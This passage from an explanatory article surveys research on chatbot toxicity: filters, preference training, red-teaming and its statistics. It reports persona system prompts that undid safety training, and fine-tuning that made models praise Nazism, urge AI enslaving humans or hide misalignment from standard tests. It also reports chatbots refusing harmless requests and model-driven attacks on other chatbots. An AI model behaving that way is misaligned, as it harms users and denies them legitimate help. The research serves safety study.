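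Llama Guard 4 scored lower than its predecessor here, although its F1 score for English text was eight points higher in Meta's own tests. The two sets of tests use different definitions of "unsafe", so both results can be right. Larger filters are not reliably better either. The largest model tested in *GLiGuard* (2026) was the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's ShieldGemma, and it did substantially worse than several smaller ones.

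High scores on public tests may also overstate how well a filter handles new attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that filters performed much worse on prompts that did not come from public test sets, possibly because developers had trained them on the public examples. To avoid being misled, a company can have people attack its system and keep their messages secret from whoever trains the filter.

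Commercial moderation services still have trouble with politely worded hatred and identity terms, as early classifiers did. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to services from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and to Perspective. OpenAI's and Amazon's did slightly better than the others, but all five missed too much hate expressed in coded or indirect language, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. They also flagged too many reclaimed slurs and too much counter-speech (replies that challenge hatred). Such a filter could block a chatbot's answer for repeating a bigot's words in order to reject them, yet allow an answer that blandly agreed with the bigot.

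## Training the model to answer well, and how instructions can undo it

A filter does not make the chatbot less likely to draft an insult, and when a user makes a bigoted remark, the filter changes the subject instead of letting the chatbot answer. Developers therefore also train the chatbot itself to answer well. The main method is preference training, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to write more answers like the ones people chose.

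### From comparisons to a reward

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They worked in three steps:

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This set had about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model wrote several answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
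3. The first model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

In step 2, training adjusts the scores until they predict people's choices. The usual formula is

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have the same score, the predicted chance is 50 per cent, and if A leads by two points, it is 88 per cent. Suppose a user writes that women exaggerate their problems at work. One draft reply is "so true" and the other disagrees politely. If contractors keep choosing polite disagreement, the reward model learns to score it higher, and step 3 makes the chatbot more likely to write it. Step 3 also penalises the chatbot for moving too far from the starting model's word probabilities, which helps preserve what the model learned in pre-training.

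Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time, but toxicity improved much less. On RealToxicityPrompts, InstructGPT wrote about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer. Without that request, the two models did about equally well, according to both Perspective and human raters. Because OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to follow instructions, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's when the researchers asked for a toxic answer.

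The model from step 1, which had learned only from written examples, was the least toxic in the comparison. But raters liked its continuations least and thought they fitted the prompts worst. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it wrote very short or broken text.

The rewards also reflect the taste of a small group. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. To save money, OpenAI assigned most comparisons to only one contractor each.

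### Judging by written principles

A developer can make judgments more consistent by writing down what counts as a bad answer. Google did this for LaMDA, a family of chatbots with up to 137 billion parameters. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a list of safety objectives derived from the company's published AI principles, covering problems such as harmful suggestions and unfair bias. Workers held 8,000 conversations with LaMDA. Some were ordinary, some touched on sensitive subjects, and in others the workers tried to make the bot violate the objectives. Three other workers checked each reply. It counted as safe if, for every objective, at least two of them saw no violation.

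Google then trained LaMDA to predict these ratings as well as to write replies. The finished model drafts several replies, estimates how safe each one is, drops those below a threshold and sends the best of the rest. Google also used the predicted ratings to pick 800,000 good turns from 2.5 million in the pre-training conversations, and fine-tuned LaMDA on them. LaMDA's training did not use reinforcement learning.

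The extra training raised the share of safe replies from 88.0 to 95.2 per cent on 1,458 test turns from the hostile conversations. Making the model bigger helped much less. The two-billion-parameter version scored 84.8 per cent without the extra training and 93.8 per cent with it, well above the largest model without it. In one example, the model without the extra training answered a question about skin colour with a stream of swearing, while LaMDA replied that colour has nothing to do with being better or worse. However, the safety score covers much more than rudeness, and on a separate set of questions chosen to expose weaknesses, the average toxicity score fell only from 0.19 to 0.14.

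Once the principles are written down, a language model can apply them in place of human judges, as Llama Guard does with its policy. Anthropic calls its version of this approach Constitutional AI. It costs less than paying people to compare answers, but if the judging model misses politely worded hatred, the chatbot will not learn to avoid it.

### Direct preference optimisation

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning is complicated. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a simpler method, DPO, which trains the chatbot directly on the pairs of answers. In the paper's tests, DPO matched or outperformed reinforcement learning.

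The developer keeps a frozen copy of the starting model. For each pair, the training program works out how much likelier the preferred answer is in the new model than in the frozen copy, and does the same for the rejected answer. It then adjusts the new model to widen the gap, by reducing this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P_new(preferred) / P_old(preferred)) − log(P_new(rejected) / P_old(rejected))])

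The function σ, from the reward formula, turns any number into a probability, and β controls how closely the new model must stick to the old one. At the start, the two models are the same, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If the polite disagreement then becomes twice as likely and "so true" half as likely, the bracket equals log 4. With β set to 1, σ gives 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

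*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains why no reward model is needed. In reinforcement learning with the penalty described above, the ideal model gives each answer a probability P_new proportional to P_old × e^(reward/β). Solving for the reward gives β × log(P_new / P_old) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. That term cancels out when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so the model's own probabilities can replace the reward.

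The loss depends only on how likely the model is to give each answer, so a model could lower it either by becoming unable to write insults or by keeping the ability and using it less.

### What the training leaves behind

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined GPT-2 medium, a small model, to see which of these had happened. Each layer of a language model adds many vectors (lists of numbers) to a running internal summary of the text. Each vector has a trigger that sets how strongly the layer adds it, and each makes certain next words more likely. The researchers trained a simple toxicity classifier on the summary, then searched for vectors that pointed in a similar direction to the one the classifier had learned for "toxic". Several of these promoted swearwords and insults.

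The researchers then applied DPO, using pairs that matched a continuation from plain GPT-2 with a toxic one from GPT-2 steered by PPLM. On 1,199 of the hardest prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the toxic vectors were almost unchanged. Tiny changes across many layers had shifted the internal summary just enough that it triggered those vectors less.

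To check this explanation, Lee and colleagues made the triggers of only seven toxic vectors ten times as large. The toxicity score went back up to 0.458, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. This change requires access to the weights, so nobody can make it by typing a message to a chatbot, but it shows that DPO had suppressed the toxic behaviour in this model without removing it.

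Later work on larger models confirmed part of this account. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, studied Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B as well as GPT-2. DPO roughly halved toxicity in all of them, and again hardly changed the weights. To test how much the toxic vectors mattered, the researchers set the strength of the 256 most toxic vectors in each original model to their post-DPO values. This reproduced 24 per cent of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 17 per cent in Mistral and only about 3 per cent in Llama and Gemma.

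Most of the effect came from small shifts spread over the whole network. After DPO, about half of the vectors contributed less to toxicity and the rest contributed more, with a net reduction. Yang and colleagues infer that a small disturbance almost anywhere might bring the toxicity back, but they did not test this. The largest of these models has eight billion parameters, and both studies used DPO alone, on pairs made for the purpose. It is still unclear whether the much longer training of a commercial chatbot also leaves toxic behaviour intact underneath, though experiments on what brings such behaviour back give indirect evidence that it does.

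### Assigning a persona

The easiest way to change a chatbot's behaviour is to rewrite its system prompt. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (March 2023), Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues used the system prompt to tell ChatGPT's model, gpt-3.5-turbo, to speak exactly like one of 90 personas. These included politicians, dictators, journalists, athletes and simple types such as "a bad person". They then asked for remarks about 123 subjects, including countries, religions and professions, mostly with requests such as "Say something bad about" the subject. They took five answers to each request and kept the highest Perspective score.

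The table gives the average of these scores, the share of requests for something toxic that the model answered rather than declined, and its average score when continuing text from RealToxicityPrompts.

| Persona | Toxicity of remarks | Toxic requests answered | Toxicity of continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% | 0.09 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% | 0.09 |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 38% | 0.11 |
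| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% | 0.42 |
| Businesspeople (average) | 0.15 | 52% | 0.11 |
| Journalists (average) | 0.29 | 70% | 0.15 |
| Dictators (average) | 0.40 | 86% | 0.16 |

A two-sentence instruction from the operator undid most of the model's safety training, much as the single "hostile" label had done to Xu and colleagues' chatbots. This is unsurprising when the operator asks for "a bad person". The figures for journalists are more worrying, because a company might choose a journalist persona in good faith and get a chatbot that answers most requests for abuse. Even "a normal person" nearly tripled the share of such requests that the model answered, although its remarks were hardly more toxic.

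These scores exaggerate what ordinary users would see, since the requests invited abuse and only the worst of five answers counted. They also come from a 2023 model, and current models may resist such personas better or imitate them more convincingly.

### Narrow training that changes the whole character

Fine-tuning can have a similar effect even when nobody asks the model to play a bad character. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not mention them. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model sometimes produced answers that praised Nazi ideology, said that AI should enslave humans, or suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. On eight selected questions, 20 per cent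 of its answers were of this kind, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50 per cent. The researchers call this effect "emergent misalignment".

They also trained comparison models on secure code, and on the same insecure code in conversations where the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Neither had this effect, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. The researchers suggest that the model learned from the apparent intention behind the answers, since someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program without saying so is probably malicious in other ways too.

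Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. To find out what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They compared 2.1 million features before and after the training, picked the 1,000 that had increased most and tested what each one did.

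The feature with the strongest influence was one they named "toxic persona". In ordinary text it responds mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the activity of the original GPT-4o made that model misaligned, and subtracting it from the retrained models suppressed their misalignment. Several other influential features related to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many kinds of character in pre-training, including villains. Training it on bad advice, which a villain would give, would then strengthen the villain character and affect the model's answers on other subjects too.

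Later work supports this. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four models that anyone can download. Strengthening a single feature made up to 62 per cent of answers misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant part of a model's internal activity before any harmful fine-tuning, which makes it a more plausible cause than a pattern found only after a model has become misaligned.

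The effect doesn't require training. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tested prompts that included harmful advice as examples of how the assistant had answered. Human raters then found broadly misaligned answers to other questions in 31 per cent of cases with financial advice and 26 per cent with sports advice. When the same sports advice appeared as a document to read, the rate was 1.3 per cent. This suggests that harmful text on a web page a chatbot fetches may be less of a risk than harmful text in its own earlier replies, if it treats those replies as examples.

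All of this bears on toxicity only indirectly. Wang and colleagues counted answers that either showed an intention to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts, and an insult may do neither. Most of the examples are dangerous advice rather than slurs. But a chatbot playing a villain sometimes produces toxic text too, as the praise of Nazism shows.

### How easily it can be reversed, and how often it happens

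Wang and colleagues reversed the change quickly. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. A similar amount of correct health advice brought the rate down to 0.5 per cent. On broader tests, some bad behaviour remained above its original level.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on such quick cures. It also found that misalignment vanished after a few good examples, but attributed most of this to a difference in length between the good and bad answers. Once the lengths were evened out, models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly. The paper concludes that the whole phenomenon is more fragile than earlier work suggested and depends on minor properties of the training data.

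Attempts to reproduce the effect in other models have often failed. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, confirmed it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 downloadable models with between 4 and 671 billion parameters. They trained each model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, with different random starting points, and had it complete 240 neutral sentence openings. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large, became significantly worse with insecure code both times. Three others did so once. Schreiber and Goldstein also note that the eight questions behind the 20 per cent figure had been selected because they drew interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

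Even that figure may be partly unrelated to harmful data. *Position* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned on harmless but odd preferences, such as unusual tastes in art. By the usual criteria, 5.9 per cent of the coherent answers were misaligned, and 4.5 per cent were after training on a taste for toilet humour. An earlier experiment with insecure code had produced 4.0 per cent. Either almost any strange training makes a model slightly misaligned, or the automatic grader wrongly marks strange answers as misaligned.

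Newer models are not clearly safer. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight downloadable models. The two most recent, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least overall, but deception increased in all eight.

Researchers also disagree about whether stopping training early can prevent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that the models had learned 93 per cent of the task, on average, before misalignment appeared. In five of seven cases, a developer could have stopped early and lost less than a tenth of the skill. Betley and colleagues had doubted that this would work, because their 32-billion-parameter model kept improving at the task after misalignment appeared. Both can be right, since a developer who stops early may lose some skill but gain safety.

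There is strong evidence that narrow training can change a model's character, at least in GPT-4o and a few other very large models, but much weaker evidence on how often this happens by accident. Wang and colleagues found no misalignment in their tests until a quarter of the health advice, or three quarters of the code, was bad. Few companies would overlook errors on that scale, though the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad.

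### Testing again after every change

These experiments support running a new safety test whenever a developer changes the persona, system prompt or fine-tuning data. The case is strongest for the system prompt, where Deshpande and colleagues measured a large effect from two sentences. Operators also change it most often and with the least formality, as happened with Grok. Fine-tuning has a less predictable effect, which is also a reason to test.

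The test has to use the same system prompt as the public chatbot. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained models on insecure code mixed with examples of helpful and harmless answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 seemed aligned on standard tests, regardless of how much insecure code the mix contained. But with a system prompt about coding, it gave misaligned answers, and did so more often when the mix contained more insecure code. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 behaved similarly. A company that fine-tunes a model, tests it with a blank system prompt and then adds its own could miss the problem.

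A new test should include ordinary conversation as well as attacks. The models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code usually refused harmful requests but gave malicious answers to innocent questions.

After rewording a system prompt, an operator can run a first check of 60 independent test answers in minutes. If the change makes 5 per cent of answers bad, the check has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. It is unlikely to catch a rise from one bad answer in 100,000 to one in 1,000, which would still embarrass the operator of a large public service, so it can't replace the longer test before release.

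### Refusing harmless requests

A chatbot can also do well on a safety test by refusing or evading everything, so each round of safety training risks making it less useful. InstructGPT already had a mild form of this problem. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed factors such as the cannonball's size and weight. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they had told the contractors to reward humility.

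Deshpande and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how often ChatGPT refused harmless requests in 2023. Of their 123 subjects, 30 (24 per cent) could be insulted without hurting anyone. These were activities such as singing, adjectives such as "radiant" and forms of government such as oligarchy. Without a persona, ChatGPT answered only 13 per cent of requests for something toxic. Assuming an equal number of requests for each subject, it must have refused almost half of the harmless ones, even if it refused every request about a country, a religion or a person. The true share was probably higher, since it is unlikely that it answered only harmless requests.

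The same problem had appeared in BlenderBot. After Xu and colleagues trained it to respond safely, it changed the subject in response to many harmless Reddit comments.

A developer who measures only toxicity will therefore tend to choose the chatbot that refuses most. To prevent this, the developer should also test the chatbot on prompts it should answer, and report the share it refuses alongside the share of toxic replies. Good candidates are harmless questions that mention a minority, use dialect or quote bigotry to disagree with it, because classifiers often flag these by mistake and a model that learns from those classifiers may refuse them.

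## Testing a chatbot by attacking it before release

A developer who has filtered a chatbot's output and trained it to answer well still needs to know how often the finished system fails. The usual way to find out is red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures before other people do. The work has six steps:

1. Choose the failures to look for and write down what counts as one.
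2. Recruit attackers, who can be paid workers, specialists or other language models.
3. Have them talk to the chatbot as the public will meet it, with the same filter and system prompt.
4. Judge the replies.
5. Fix whatever caused the bad ones.
6. Attack again with new messages, since the repaired system will probably handle the old ones.

### Choosing the failures

*SAFETYKIT* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022) sorts a chatbot's failures into three effects. Tay is again the example of the instigator effect. The yea-sayer effect here covers any bad response to a harmful remark. In the impostor effect, the bot gives a false impression of what it is or can do, for instance by giving medical advice it isn't competent to give.

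SafetyKit is a free set of tools that developers can run on any chatbot that returns text. To test for the instigator effect, it sends the chatbot 180 messages of each of four kinds: friendly chat, ordinary tweets, offensive messages, and attacks from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue collection. It then checks the replies with a list of offensive words, the classifier that Facebook researchers trained in 2019, and Perspective. The table gives the share of replies that at least one of these tools flagged. DialoGPT is a version of GPT-2 trained on Reddit conversations, and Kuki is a chatbot that mostly follows handwritten rules.

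| Chatbot | Friendly chat | Tweets | Offensive messages | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, 90 million parameters | 1.1% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 19.4% |
| BlenderBot, 2.7 billion parameters | 2.8% | 15.0% | 28.3% | 23.3% |
| DialoGPT | 8.9% | 13.3% | 44.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.8% | 11.1% | 40.6% | 36.1% |
| Kuki | 6.1% | 9.4% | 26.7% | 9.4% |

DialoGPT and Kuki appear much safer under attack than when users are simply rude. Dinan and colleagues suggest that the bots may not understand the subtler attacks, or that the tools may miss replies that are subtly offensive. There is good reason to doubt the tools, because when Xu and colleagues showed people the larger BlenderBot's replies to the same 180 attacks, the judges found 45 per cent unacceptable, about twice the share that the tools flagged. Part of the gap arises because the judges also counted mild offences.

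In a separate check on 500 labelled messages, the word list was right 94 per cent of the time when it flagged a message, but it found only 7 per cent of the offensive ones. Perspective found 35 per cent and the 2019 classifier 49 per cent, with more false alarms.

It is even harder to test automatically whether a chatbot agrees with bigoted remarks. SafetyKit combines 17 social groups, ten insulting adjectives and three sentence patterns into 510 such remarks, then uses four methods to decide whether the bot's reply endorses each one. The methods often give conflicting results. More than half of DialoGPT's replies began "I don't know why you're being downvoted" and went on to agree with the user. A method that looks for negations counts these replies as disagreement because they contain "don't", while one that looks for positive sentiment counts them as agreement.

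Three of the researchers labelled 75 replies themselves. A classifier trained on the hostile conversations matched their labels best, with a correlation of 0.61. Sentiment reached only 0.22, and negation was no better than chance. The labellers also doubted that agreement with the offensive remark was the right thing to measure, because a reply like "I'm not sure what you mean by that" does not endorse a racist remark but is still a weak response to it.

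Small changes in wording also altered the results. The larger BlenderBot could reply "I know, right?" to one remark and "I don't think..." to another that differed only by "I think" or "usually". For that bot, the hostile-conversation classifier gave the same result for all three versions of a remark only 57 per cent of the time. A developer who tests one wording of each insult may therefore pass a bot that fails on another wording.

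SafetyKit has no test for the impostor effect, both because the researchers found few usable tools and because the right answer to a medical question depends on the user and the emergency. It covers only English, mostly written by paid American workers. Dinan and colleagues recommend SafetyKit as a first check, followed by human evaluation, and warn that a top result is not enough to justify a release.

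### Bots that take the user's side

Chatbots may have learned to agree with bigots from how people behave online. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) collected 2,000 Reddit threads and had DialoGPT and GPT-3 write a reply to each. Five paid workers then labelled whether each comment was offensive and whether each reply agreed with the comments before it.

Reddit users agreed with 42 per cent of offensive comments but only 13 per cent of safe ones. The researchers suspect that users seldom answer an offensive comment unless they share its view. Training data from such threads therefore contains far more agreement with bigotry than a random group of readers would express. DialoGPT and GPT-3 were both almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

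DialoGPT's developers had removed threads containing offensive phrases from its training data, but the model still wrote 179 offensive replies to the 2,000 test threads, compared with GPT-3's 389. Only 3 per cent of DialoGPT's offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 40 per cent of GPT-3's.

The researchers also compared four chatbots on 250 threads that ended in an offensive comment, with people judging the replies:

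| Chatbot | Offensive replies | Replies that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 26.0% | 21.2% |
| BlenderBot | 13.6% | 26.0% |
| DialoGPT, further trained on safe, neutral replies | 18.4% | 17.2% |
| DialoGPT, with labels for safe and neutral replies | 22.8% | 21.6% |

BlenderBot was the least offensive of the four chatbots, but it agreed with users most often. Consistent with its training on friendly conversations, it often opened with "I know right?", whatever the user had just said. A company that measured only offensive language would have picked BlenderBot as the safest. Further training on replies that were both safe and neutral reduced offensive replies by only 29 per cent and agreement by only 19 per cent.

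Nobody had a reliable automatic way to count how often the chatbots agreed. The workers' labels for agreement were only weakly consistent, at 0.22 out of 1, and the best classifier had an F1 score below 0.5 for detecting it. The automatic count also underestimated agreement for all four chatbots, so people need to read the conversations to find this failure.

### Messages that look harmless

A tester who sends a chatbot only insults will miss many of its toxic replies. In *Why So Toxic?* (2022), Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues sent two chatbots a million comments from /pol/, the 4chan board where Tay's attackers had gathered. They counted a message or reply as toxic if it scored at least 0.5 on Perspective. The small BlenderBot gave toxic replies to 8.4 per cent of the comments, and 62 per cent of those replies were to comments that scored below 0.5.

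The bot gave toxic replies to 11 per cent of toxic messages and 7 per cent of non-toxic ones, but the non-toxic messages were far more numerous. When the messages were comments from four Reddit forums, at most 1.5 per cent of exchanges with either bot consisted of a harmless-looking message and a toxic reply.

Perspective often misses coded hate, so some of the /pol/ comments it scored as harmless must have been hateful. But many of the comments it scored as harmless were questions about race, gender or politics, which fits what Xu and colleagues found when they told workers to ask open questions instead of swearing.

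The researchers then trained GPT-2 on the harmless-looking messages that had drawn toxic replies, so that it would write more like them. They tested its messages on three chatbots not used in the training. The messages drew toxic replies 3.3 per cent of the time from a medium-sized BlenderBot, 6.7 per cent from a large one and 8.3 per cent from DialoGPT. Choosing the starting material more carefully raised the rates to between 4 and 11 per cent. An attacker can therefore develop messages on a freely available bot and use them against another.

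A safety filter cut the success rates to 0.5, 1.2 and 3.8 per cent but made the chatbots considerably less useful. By contrast, Xu and colleagues' judges liked BlenderBot about as well with a filter as without one. The other two defences kept the chatbots useful but stopped only some of the attacks.

### Paying people to attack

Anthropic ran one of the largest early tests in which people attacked a chatbot. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 American workers make 38,961 attempts to get "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" out of an AI assistant. Most conversations lasted between one and four turns. At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave the attack two chances to succeed and produced pairs of replies that the researchers could use for preference training.

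The workers did not know which of four kinds of assistant they were attacking. Each came in three sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters:

- a plain language model with one example conversation to show it how to chat;
- the same model with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour;
- a model that drafted 16 replies and used only those that a preference model scored as least harmful;
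- a model trained by reinforcement learning to earn high scores from that preference model.

Workers judged about 35 per cent of their attacks successful. This average covers all the assistants, and almost half of the attacks were against the largest model with 14 examples, so it is weak evidence of how often attacks on the preference-trained ones succeeded.

Adding the 14 examples made no clear difference. This surprised the researchers, because the same method had reduced toxicity on fixed tests, especially in large models. They suggest that the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts are less adversarial than what a person trying to cause trouble would write. A developer who had relied on that test would have released a protection that did little against a live attacker.

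Picking the best of 16 drafts worked best according to the workers' ratings, although the researchers thought it often succeeded by giving evasive answers. The paper's best-known finding is that the models trained by reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three kinds did not. This result is encouraging but weaker than it sounds, because the trend appears only in the preference model's harmlessness scores, and the researchers had trained those models to get high scores from the preference model. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

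Counting attempts can also be misleading. About 50 of the workers made 80 per cent of the attacks. Some used a fill-in-the-blank template to produce many quickly, since pay depended on how many tasks they finished. A few Anthropic staff, testing informally, found a type of attack that is missing from all of the nearly 39,000 attempts, in which the user asks the assistant to play a malicious character. Ganguli and colleagues say that their preference-trained model produced offensive text in response.

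Three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations and judged whether each attack had succeeded. Their agreement was 0.49 with the attackers and 0.55 with each other. With so much disagreement, a success rate means little unless the developer also publishes who judged the replies and what rule they used.

DeepMind addressed part of this problem in Sparrow, a research chatbot. Its developers split "harmful" into separate written rules and asked raters about each one, which makes judgments more specific and shows what needs fixing. According to Google DeepMind (2022), people who tried to trick Sparrow into breaking its rules succeeded 8 per cent of the time, and about three times as often with the original model. The 8 per cent can't be compared with Anthropic's 35 per cent because the attackers, rules and counting methods all differed.

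### Having one model attack another

Human testers are slow and expensive, so Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used a language model to write the attacks. Their target was a DeepMind chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, and the attacker was also Gopher. They had it continue a list of questions to ask someone until it had generated half a million different ones. The chatbot answered each question, and a classifier trained on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue conversations flagged the offensive answers.

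A classifier flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's answers as offensive, or 3.7 per cent, even though only 2.3 per cent of the questions were offensive. The researchers then used the successful questions to produce harder ones. In the most aggressive version, they trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the chatbot gave an offensive answer. It succeeded more than 40 per cent of the time, but 78 per cent of its questions contained the same word because it kept exploiting one weakness it had found.

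A penalty for straying too far from ordinary text prevents some of this. With a stronger penalty, the machine's questions were about as varied and effective as those that paid workers had written. Developers need varied attacks to see how many different weaknesses there are, and narrow ones to see how badly a single weakness can be exploited.

People and machines tend to find different failures. Of the workers' opening questions, 36 per cent were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19 per cent for any machine method. Perez and colleagues recommend using the machine alongside people, not in their place. The machine's results depend on the classifier that grades them, which can miss whole types of offence, and people should check a sample of what it flags.

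Having many failures makes their causes easier to find. The researchers sorted the failed questions into 100 groups of similar questions and read the answers. Some were discriminatory jokes that the chatbot had memorized, which a developer can delete from the training data. Others helped identify phrases worth blocking or changes to make to the chatbot's instructions. When the researchers had the models hold whole conversations, one offensive reply made later ones more likely, so a system should end or redirect such a conversation early.

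### What a clean result proves

Suppose that, after all the repairs, attackers send 10,000 new messages and find no failures. If the chatbot fails on a share *p* of such messages, and every message is an independent try, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 95 per cent confidence, a tester can rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean test less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate that remains possible is the 3/*n* limit already used for RealToxicityPrompts:

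(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

If a chatbot gives no toxic replies to 10,000 test messages, the 95 per cent upper limit on its rate of toxic replies is about 0.03 per cent. A service that sends a million replies a day could then produce up to 300 toxic ones daily. It could also produce none, because 0.03 per cent is only an upper limit. To lower the limit to one a day, the developer would need three million test messages with no toxic replies.

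If the test finds one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 470 toxic replies a day. Repairing that failure does not bring the limit back to 3/*n*, because the repaired chatbot is a different system and the developer must test it with 10,000 new messages.

The best of SafetyKit's tools finds only 49 per cent of offensive replies. If a classifier like that is the judge, 10,000 clean results provide only as much evidence as about 4,900 from a judge that misses nothing, and the upper limit on offensive replies doubles to roughly 600 a day.

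Real users break the assumptions in more serious ways. Perez and colleagues point out that a clean test is evidence of low risk only for the kind of message tested. In their own results, the same chatbot failed on 3.7 per cent of one set of questions and more than 40 per cent of another, so no single number could describe its failure rate.

Users also copy one another, as Tay's did. A chatbot that gives a toxic reply to one ordinary message in 100,000 would give about ten in a million messages. If somebody then posted an attack that works 40 per cent of the time, and 1,000 people tried it that afternoon, they would get about 400 more. A test of independent messages cannot predict this, because the danger comes from the worst message anybody finds rather than the average one.

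The test messages may not be independent either. A developer learns little more from 10,000 messages built from 100 templates than from a few hundred varied ones. The 3/*n* rule is most useful for rejecting exaggerated claims of safety. For example, a company that has run 500 tests without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 0.6 per cent, even under ideal conditions.

### Tests by developers and outsiders in 2025 and 2026

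Developers now usually summarise their safety tests in a system card, a document published with a new model. Kini and colleagues found that these reports concentrate on dangerous requests and seldom measure toxicity. Daniel Kelley of the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism, similarly said in JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem* that companies were more focused on catastrophic harms.

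The ADL has published its own comparisons of chatbots. The first, in March 2025, collected 34,400 responses in six categories, according to The Algemeiner's *AI Language Models Promote Antisemitism and Anti-Israel Bias, ADL Warns* (2025). One category, conspiracy theories unrelated to Jews, served as a control to show whether a chatbot handled antisemitic theories worse than others or was credulous about conspiracy theories in general. All the chatbots responded badly to the statement that Jews in business go out of their way to hire other Jews.

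In a statement carried by the Israeli site Madan, Meta objected that people usually ask AI tools open questions rather than making them choose from a list of prepared answers. This is a fair criticism of the test's realism, but it does not show that the chatbots do better in real use.

The ADL's next test, reported in *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), included open questions. Between August and October 2025, researchers held more than 25,000 chats with six models, using survey questions, open prompts, longer conversations, documents to summarise and images to interpret. People and AI systems judged the results. On average, the models did best on the survey questions and worst on the summaries. If anything, the multiple-choice format may have overstated how well the models perform.

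Swindle's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism* lists the overall scores out of 100: 80 for Claude, 57 for ChatGPT, 50 for DeepSeek, 49 for Gemini, 31 for Llama and 21 for Grok. The index measures whether a model recognises and rebuts hateful ideas, so a model loses points if it summarises an antisemitic document without comment, a failure close to the yea-sayer effect. A low score therefore does not mean that a model often insults Jews. Some models did worse and wrote hateful material on request, including a video script that blamed "Jewish-controlled central banks" for economic collapses.

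The scores also depend on how the ADL defines antisemitism. The ADL divides the material into anti-Jewish, anti-Zionist and extremist content, and people disagree sharply about when opposition to Zionism is antisemitic. The models did better on old anti-Jewish tropes, such as the claim that Jews control the media, than on anti-Zionist material, so someone who rejects the ADL's definition would dispute part of the shortfall. That objection would not apply to extremist content, where the models did worst.

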